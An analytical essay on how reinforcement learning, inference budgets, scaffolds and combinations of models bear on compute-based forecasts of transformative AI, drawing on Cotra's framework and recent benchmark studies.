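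3. The software compares the attempts at each task and adjusts the weights to make the outputs in the better ones more likely.

Xiaomi tracked both of its models on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, during training. Each training step involves about 25,000 attempts and around three billion tokens.

| Model | Start of reinforcement learning | End | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 48.7 | 65.7 | $0.9 million |
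| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 58.4 | 72.6 | $2.6 million |

For less than a million dollars, the smaller model improved to well above the larger model's starting performance. The larger model still had the best final performance, so its size still mattered.

Xiaomi doesn't compare this cost with the cost of pretraining, which one can estimate. A common rule is that pretraining takes six FLOP per active parameter per token. The Pro model has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, so pretraining would have taken about $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and with the range of hardware efficiency that Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates, that would have cost between $12 million and $28 million. Reinforcement learning therefore cost perhaps a tenth to a fifth as much as pretraining, far more than the 1% that was typical before late 2024. According to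 Digital Applied, the software company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model took more compute for post-training than for pretraining.

Scores eventually level off as reinforcement learning increases. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate as an S-shaped curve that approaches a ceiling as compute grows. A method that does better in a small run can do worse in a large one, so the choice of method matters as well as the amount of compute.

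Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pretraining affects these gains. Varying both stages would be far too expensive with frontier models, so they used chess. They pretrained small models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles, where the model earned a reward only if every move was correct. Over the range they tested, the score $R$ rose with reinforcement-learning compute $C$ roughly as

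$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B \log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. Each tenfold increase in compute thus added $B$ to the score. Longer pretraining raised both the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and $B$ itself. With a small total budget, it was best to spend nearly everything on pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the budget increased.

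If large language models behave like this, reinforcement learning can replace some pretraining but works better with more pretraining. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a language model on mathematics, but that model had only a billion parameters.

Long tasks may also make reinforcement learning require much more compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that a model might write a million tokens on each attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half. If the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, the model gets at most one bit of information from those million tokens. This resembles the effective horizon in Cotra's formula, where slower feedback also means more compute. Xiaomi's approach reduces the problem somewhat by having graders rank successful attempts, so each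 one provides more information than a pass or a fail.

### Tokens per task

A developer can also raise an agent's score by letting it work longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this. In the main experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted five benchmarks in the same ReAct-style scaffold, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The scaffold summarised old context when it grew too long and allowed the agent to submit up to 999 answers. In one of the two conditions, the agent learned whether each answer was correct.

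Larger token budgets helped a lot on command-line tasks and research mathematics, but little on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The scores with correctness feedback overstate the performance most users would get, since most users can't tell an agent whether its answer is right.

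AISI also compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly as human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's round figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and billions for a week's work, imply a steeper rise. An agent with a fixed token limit will therefore fail long tasks that its model could do with more tokens.

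The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

Inference compute is a separate source of performance, but how much it helps depends on the model. AISI found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in a simulated attack on a company network. Eighteen months of new models brought a much larger gain: at a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6.

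With a weak enough model, extra spending may achieve nothing. In 2026, METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR reran their final versions, the gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but METR estimates that at budgets above about $3,000, human programmers would have achieved more for the same money.

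In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord concludes from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since then. It agrees that inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve, but says reinforcement learning can also make tasks possible that no amount of inference would.

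### Training inside the scaffold

During reinforcement learning, an agent needs a scaffold to run in. A company that sells a coding agent could train the model in the same scaffold its product uses. The model would then practise with the product's tools, error messages and way of summarising old context. Training would reward habits that work in that scaffold, so the engineers' design would shape the model's weights. For example, if the scaffold regularly deleted old tool results, the model might learn to write down important details before they disappeared.

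This makes it difficult to divide the credit for a score. Suppose a developer trained two copies of a pretrained model, one in scaffold A and one in scaffold B, with these invented results:

| | Run in A | Run in B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in A | 60% | 45% |
| Trained in B | 45% | 60% |

The scaffolds are equally good, but anyone who could test only the copy trained in A would conclude that A added 15 points. Outsiders are nearly always in this position, because they can switch scaffolds but can't repeat the training.

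Xiaomi trained its model across many small scaffolds built from interchangeable prompts, tools and methods of managing context. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that training in a single scaffold may tie the model's strategies to that scaffold. It also rejects training in finished products such as Codex or Xiaomi's own MiMo Code. The parts of these products are hard to vary separately, and their long prompts contain instructions that the reward doesn't measure, so the model would learn to ignore those instructions.

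By contrast, the CORE-Bench team and Gundlach et al. suggested that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code based only on scores.

The mixing matters less for the forecast than for dividing up credit, because practice in a scaffold still takes training compute. A forecast that counted only pretraining would miss all of that compute. In Xiaomi's larger run, generating attempts took 43.8% of the cost and grading them 12.7%, so more than half of the money went on running models instead of updating weights.

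### Which compute to forecast

Pretraining compute is the weakest candidate. It predicts ability well within a model family, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that it makes later reinforcement learning more effective. But according to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though agents improved enormously over that period.

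Total training compute, which includes reinforcement learning, tracks capability somewhat better, and will probably track it more closely as post-training takes up more of the budget. GPT-5 is still a counterexample, because its total was probably also lower than GPT-4.5's. So the fourth premise is false if it means that every better model needs a bigger training run. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that more compute produces a better model when the methods stay the same.

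Effective compute avoids the GPT-5 problem, since better post-training counts as an increase in $A$. But this risks making the premise true by definition. Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. By that measure, any model that scores higher has more effective compute, whatever caused the improvement. The measure is useful for forecasting only if one can predict $A$ independently, and Cotra's assumption of steady halving would not have predicted a tenfold efficiency gain within about a year.

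Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to predict it. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute is what limits the number of experiments. The growth rate $g_A$ of algorithmic progress then settles at a fixed multiple $k$ of the growth rate $g_E$ of compute for experiments. If agents' time horizons follow a power law in effective compute with exponent $\gamma$, they grow at the rate

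$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A) = \gamma\,(g_C + k\,g_E)$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute. If spending on training and experiments slows by half, so does the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend.

They tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where compute varies but the methods stay nearly the same. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, though the curve flattened somewhat at the top. The test covered only two families, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. They also assume that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, and that time horizons grow at a constant rate, doubling every seven months. METR's later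 figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 imply a doubling about every five months.

Still, Whitfill and colleagues offer the most defensible version of the fourth premise, because much of the money goes to compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research compute also rose from about $5 billion that year to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who tracked total research compute would have seen growth while compute for the final training run fell, but would no longer be estimating the cost of training one model.

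## Whether one trained model is the right unit for the forecast

If no scaffold can make up for a much weaker model, and a better model takes more training compute when methods stay the same, it seems to follow that a forecast should track one trained model. A transformative system needs a model of at least a certain quality, so it can't exist until someone can afford the training run that produces that model. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, compute is a key bottleneck in her framework, so FLOP can serve as a proxy for the date.

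Scaffolds usually don't increase training costs, because even a scaffold that runs fifty copies of a model uses one set of weights, which the developer trained once.

However, this reasoning has a gap because the experiments on scaffolds don't compare one general model with several models, each trained for part of the work. They only compare a better model with better software around a weaker one. Cotra deliberately left open the possibility that the work would be split among models. She told Filan that Open Philanthropy often pictured either one deep-learning model or a cluster of similar ones, and that it had worded its definition of transformative AI to avoid debates about whether the result would be a single program.

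If a developer trains $n$ models with compute $C_1, \ldots, C_n$, and a single model that does all their work equally well would need $C^*$, then the several models are cheaper to train when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i < C^*$$

If a different company trains each model, only the largest $C_i$ has to be below $C^*$, because nobody pays for more than one run.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer a question, then gave all the answers to further models, which used them to write new ones. With only open-source models, this method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. The score is a system's win rate against reference answers, as decided by a judge based on GPT-4.

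The comparison changes both the number of models and the number of answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separated these changes. In one version, six models each wrote an answer and another model call combined them. In the other, called Self-MoA, the best of the six wrote all six answers. The mix scored 59.1% and the repeated model 65.7%. On their own, the best model scored 53.1% and the weakest 25.4%, so the mix probably scored lower because it replaced some of the best model's answers with worse ones.

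Li and colleagues then tried a setting that should favour mixing. They took three small models, one strong in general knowledge (MMLU), one in working out what short programs do (CRUX), and one in competition mathematics (MATH). They tested 13 mixes of six answers from these models, and the general-knowledge model combined the answers in each mix.

| Setup | MMLU | CRUX | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
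| General model, one answer | 66.2 | 36.3 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| Coding model, one answer | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Maths model, one answer | 54.4 | 27.9 | 69.6 | 50.6 |
| Best mix on average, six answers | 65.8 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 60.0 |
| Best model for each subject, six answers | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 | 62.7 |

Taking six answers from the best model for each subject beat all 13 mixes on all three tests, but it requires knowing the subject in advance. Without that knowledge, the best single model to sample repeatedly was the coding model, which averaged 59.7. Two of the mixes beat it by less than half a point.

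Li and colleagues present this as evidence for using one strong model repeatedly, but choosing the best model for each subject already uses three trained models. Sending each question to the right specialist, with only one answer per question, would average 61.7, which is 7 points above the best single model with one answer and above the best mix of models with six. The gain here therefore comes from dividing the work among the models, and blending their answers adds little. The tests make this division easy because their questions come sorted by subject, whereas a real project may need coding and mathematics in the same step.

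A weak combiner may also have lowered the mixes' scores. On MATH, every mix did worse than the maths model alone, and the general model that combined the answers was much weaker at mathematics.

Across about 70 combinations of models and sampling settings, Li and colleagues found that performance improved with both the average quality of the answers and their diversity. An increase of one standard deviation in quality helped 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as an increase of one standard deviation in diversity. Mixing models should therefore work best when they are about equally good and make different mistakes, but even then it may not help. For two models with almost the same MMLU score, combining three answers from each reached 70.7%, while sampling only one model repeatedly reached 71.3% or 69.0%, depending on the model.

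Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, are more optimistic about mixing. They argue that copies of one model stop helping because their outputs are so similar. In their model, each independent line of reasoning has probability $\alpha$ of uncovering missing evidence, and after $K$ such lines the share of uncertainty that remains is at most

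$$(1-\alpha)^K$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, two independent lines leave at most 49% of the uncertainty and eight leave at most 6%. Sixteen near-identical copies might count as only two lines. Yang and colleagues report that two diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. However, one of their main comparisons is between a mix of three models and the *average* of the three used separately. A mix can easily beat that average and still lose to repeated answers from the best model, as happened on AlpacaEval.

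Comparisons like this also need a fair budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers use as many tokens as a debate between $K$ agents over $T$ rounds, when each agent reads the others' latest messages:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

Here $r$ is the output's share of the tokens in a single answer. With $r = 0.5$, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, so a vote over five answers is a weak baseline. He also proves that if all agents have the same evidence, their discussion can't add information about the answer, although it can use more computation. Models with different training may still contain different information, which is probably the best theoretical reason to expect several trained models to outperform copies of one.

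Some newer systems use a trained coordinator to decide which model does what. *TRINITY* (2025) describes a coordinator with 0.6 billion parameters that directs seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system outperformed single models on four benchmarks, even when the single models had five times as many tokens. But the models ran with minimal reasoning effort and a default limit of 4,096 tokens per call, so GPT-5 was far from its best. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) reports beating the best recorded single-model scores with no such limit. Those scores came from leaderboards as well as the researchers' own tests, and the number of calls wasn't equalised, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixing models and how much from extra inference.

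Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, has the same problem. His solver combined models and scored 18.7 points above the best standalone model, but it also generated up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle from text, images and code, and had a judge read all the reasoning. On the public puzzles, the judge solved seven more test cases than a majority vote over the same candidates. On one puzzle, all 29 candidates were wrong and every model Land tried failed, which illustrates that selection can't help if no model finds the answer.

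Combining several models can also save money without raising the best performance a team can reach. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team of three agents performed nearly as well on search tasks, at 41.8% lower cost, when two of them switched from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion one. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that the performance of an automatically designed workflow with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku was largely bounded by that of the best single-model workflow, though the researchers warn that the mixed workflow was not well optimised. These savings don't bring the forecast date forward, because someone still has to train the team's strongest model.

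None of these experiments compares systems at equal training compute. A forecaster would want someone to train one general model with a given amount of compute and several specialists with the same total, then test both on work that spans the specialties. Without such a test, we know a little about how to combine finished models and very little about whether several models that each need less training compute could be built sooner than one that needs more.

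### Compute-equivalent gain

A forecaster can keep the single model as the unit and still count scaffolds. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express the benefit of a technique as the amount of training compute that would have the same effect:

1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with compute $C$, without the technique.
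2. Measure the score $p^*$ with the technique, at the same training compute.
3. Estimate the training compute $C'$ that a model would need to score $p^*$ without the technique.
4. Calculate the compute-equivalent gain, $C'/C$.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helps as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they often had to use published results to infer a lower bound on how much extra training compute a technique was worth. For example, prompting PaLM-62B to reason step by step improved its score on some sets of maths problems more than moving to PaLM-540B did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took nearly nine times as much compute (540/62).

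Their survey covers "post-training enhancements", which include scaffolds and prompts but also some training that changes the weights. The table gives some of their estimates. The last column converts each gain into years of growth in training compute, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Technique | Changes the weights? | Gain, on its best benchmarks | Inference cost | Years of growth |
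|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 | 10 times | 1.4 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times | 2.0 |
| LATS, a tree-search agent | No | Over 10 | About 80 times | 1.4 |
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | Yes | Over 20 | Unchanged | 1.9 |
| Picking from 100 answers with a trained verifier | Only the verifier's | Over 26 | 200 times | 2.0 |

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and the one-time cost of any extra training was typically below 1% of the original training cost.

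The measure works worst for agents. A bare language model can't browse the web or run code, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent on tasks that require these abilities, and the ratio is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues therefore left many scaffolds without an estimate and suggested comparing two agent scaffolds instead. That would require running several sizes of one model family, with known training compute, in both scaffolds. The 2026 comparisons of models and scaffolds rely heavily on commercial models from different companies, so they can't easily be used for this.

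Even where an estimate exists, it can be fragile. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5, which gives a gain above 10. On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, while GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5. If 15 points are worth a tenfold increase in compute, the gain is

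$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

Davidson and colleagues call this figure very uncertain because it rests on two data points. Many of the other estimates are probably also too high, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique performs well. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

### One-off and recurring gains

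Suppose a transformative model needs $10^{30}$ FLOP and a scaffold with a gain of 10 lowers this to $10^{29}$. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the date moves forward by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 5} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

The same scaffold shifts the forecast more when growth is slower. At the rates in Cotra's report, the shift would be about two and a half years. Either shift is small compared with the uncertainty about the requirement, which Cotra told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

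This calculation assumes a one-time gain. If scaffold improvements instead doubled effective compute every year, on top of the fivefold growth in training, effective compute would grow tenfold a year. The table shows the wait in years, assuming the largest affordable run today is $10^{27}$ FLOP.

| Requirement | No gain | One-off tenfold gain | Gain that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{30}$ FLOP | 4.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
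| $10^{36}$ FLOP | 12.9 | 11.4 | 9.0 |

The one-off gain saves 1.4 years in both rows. The recurring gain shortens any wait by 30%, so it saves much more time if transformative AI is far away.

Davidson and colleagues think majority voting may be a one-time gain, because there may not be much better ways to choose among answers, while prompts, tools and agent designs could keep improving. SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, tried to estimate the trend over time and concluded mainly that there wasn't enough data.

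Later models can also absorb a scaffold's gain. In the programming contests and on ARC-AGI-2, a later model overtook the scaffold within a year. Developers can then build a new scaffold around the later model, but if each new scaffold's lead is no bigger than the last one's, the forecast date is still only 1.4 years earlier, however many scaffolds follow. The date keeps moving earlier only if the lead keeps widening.

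A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same improvement twice. Cotra's forecast already includes a trend for better algorithms. If a forecaster estimates such a trend from benchmark scores that developers reached partly with better prompts and scaffolds, adding a separate compute-equivalent gain for those prompts and scaffolds would make the forecast date too early.

### Why a single multiplier fails

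Compute-equivalent gains differ greatly between tasks. Toolformer's exceeds 20 on mathematics but is about 1 on translation, where 1 means no improvement. If a scaffold had a gain of 100 on half the work that a transformative system must do and a gain of 1 on the other half, the system could do the first half 2.9 years sooner and the second half no sooner. The date of a transformation that requires all the work would not change, even though the geometric average gain of 10 suggests a shift of 1.4 years.

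The gain from scaffolding also depends on the model. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested scaffolds on questions about competition between firms. Splitting the reasoning into separate phases helped a model that already reasons at length, but made GPT-4.1-mini worse on all eight questions. Davidson and colleagues point out that the gain can be measured as either the extra compute a plain model would need to match a scaffolded one, or the compute the scaffold would save in reaching a fixed level of performance. These measures differ if the gain changes with scale. A forecast needs the saving at the level of a transformative model, which nobody can measure yet.

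Some scaffolds may depend on the stronger model they are meant to replace. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models improved GPT-5.4-mini far more than those it wrote for itself. The techniques most strongly associated with success built the structure of the task into the scaffold. Such scaffolds are useful to anyone who wants to run a cheap model. But if only a stronger model can write the scaffold, the weaker one can't reach that performance until the stronger one exists, so the gain shouldn't be subtracted from the training requirement.

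*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) provides some evidence on what a model needs to perform as well without its scaffold. It describes training "student" models to reproduce what a "teacher" model achieves inside a scaffold. Students of the same size stayed below their teachers, but larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. This fits the idea that extra compute can replace a scaffold, though the amount needed differs from one scaffold to the next. The paper also proves, under an unproven but standard assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search procedure can solve problems that no student limited to short reasoning can. For those problems, more training compute would never close the gap unless the student could also reason for longer.

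### Three possible units

A forecaster could track a single model, a model together with its scaffold and inference budget, or a system of several trained models. Each of these units accounts for different results.

| Result | Single model | Model, scaffold and budget | Several trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer Claude models raise the SWE-bench Verified score from 22% to 49% in one scaffold | Yes | Yes | Yes, but adds nothing |
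| Opus 4.5 scores 42% or 78% on CORE-Bench, depending on the scaffold | No | Yes | Only if it includes the scaffold |
| The trend in AISI's cyber time horizons is 60% steeper with a larger token budget | No | Yes | Only if it includes the budget |
| Li and colleagues' specialists average 61.7 with perfect routing, and the best one alone 54.7 | No | No | Yes |

Cotra chose the single trained model as a proxy. Its big practical advantage is that its training cost follows trends that one can extrapolate. Using it amounts to predicting that large advances will come only with new training runs. It leaves out the scaffold and everything that happens after training.

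For a model with its scaffold and budget, the forecast date would be the first year $t$ in which

$$\max_{h \in H_t} B(m_t, h, c_t) \geq B^*$$

where $m_t$ is the best model that a developer can afford to train by then, $H_t$ is the set of known scaffolds, and $c_t$ is the affordable inference budget. The single-model forecast is the special case in which scaffolds and budgets make no difference. Davidson and colleagues argue for something close to this unit when they recommend testing models for dangerous abilities with the best available enhancements, plus a safety buffer for future ones. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for benchmark scores, which they think nobody should compare without disclosing the scaffold. The difficulty is that one now has to forecast scaffolds and inference budgets as well. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple and elaborate scaffolds,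 and the one for simple scaffolds was years too late. This unit also leaves out any advantage from combining models with different training.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Eric Drexler made a similar argument in 2019, when he expected superintelligent abilities to come from many task-specific services. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are "good enough", which creates demand for specialized models and for software that routes work between them. General capability could then emerge suddenly, without a new frontier model, when someone introduces a better way of dividing up the tasks.

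The paper's main example is producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator assembles the result. The agents differ in their tools, but the example doesn't require them to have different weights. A single model with all those tools might do the whole job, and the paper notes that the agents could be copies of one base model. So the example supports including the scaffold in the unit more than it supports counting several trained models. The paper is also about safety rather than dates, and it offers no quantity like training compute to extrapolate.

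Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a language model trained to call other models, including copies of itself, and presents orchestration as the next step after ever-larger models. Sakana AI sells access to Fugu, so it has a commercial interest in that argument. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* reports that Fugu builds on the research behind TRINITY and the Conductor. Even if Fugu beats every model in its pool, other companies had to train those models first. The case for forecasting systems of models instead of single models would be stronger if a pool of cheap models matched one that cost far more to train than any of them.

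Three specialist models trained with $10^{29}$ FLOP each might do the work of a general model trained with $10^{30}$. If training compute grows fivefold a year, one developer could then train all three about nine months before it could train the general model. If three companies each trained one, the system could exist 1.4 years before the general model. It could exist a decade earlier only if the specialists took about ten million times less compute to train than the general model.

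### From benchmarks to the economy

All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, but Cotra's forecast is about economic growth. She told Filan that a sufficient system would be a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's range of tasks about as well, quickly and cheaply as the worker. An agent that does a task well on a benchmark may still be too expensive to use across the economy.

Some gains from scaffolding matter less at scale because they require much more inference compute. LATS has a gain above 10 on HumanEval but uses about 80 times as much inference compute. A company with enough hardware to run a million copies of the plain model could run only 12,500 with the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues note that inference costs matter little for demonstrating an ability once but much more for using it at large scale. A scaffold could bring forward the first demonstration of a transformative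 ability by more than it brings forward the transformation itself.

The economy may also have bottlenecks that no benchmark includes. Tomašev and colleagues compare agents with electricity and information technology, which at first lowered measured productivity while firms reorganised and brought gains only later. If connecting agents to existing businesses remains expensive, neither a better model nor a better scaffold will have much effect. Cotra suggested that developers may also be delayed because they have the compute to train a transformative model but lack the data and training environments.

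How much a scaffold could shift the date also depends on how widely AI has to automate work before growth speeds up. If growth depends on the jobs that are hardest to automate, a gain in only a few fields hardly matters, and the general model is probably the right thing to wait for. But Cotra also pictured an automated scientist or engineer that speeds up the development of other technologies. Some of the clearest gains from scaffolds and extra inference are in programming and mathematics, where an agent can often check its own work. If faster research in these fields is enough to transform the economy, a scaffold that helps only there could still bring the date forward.
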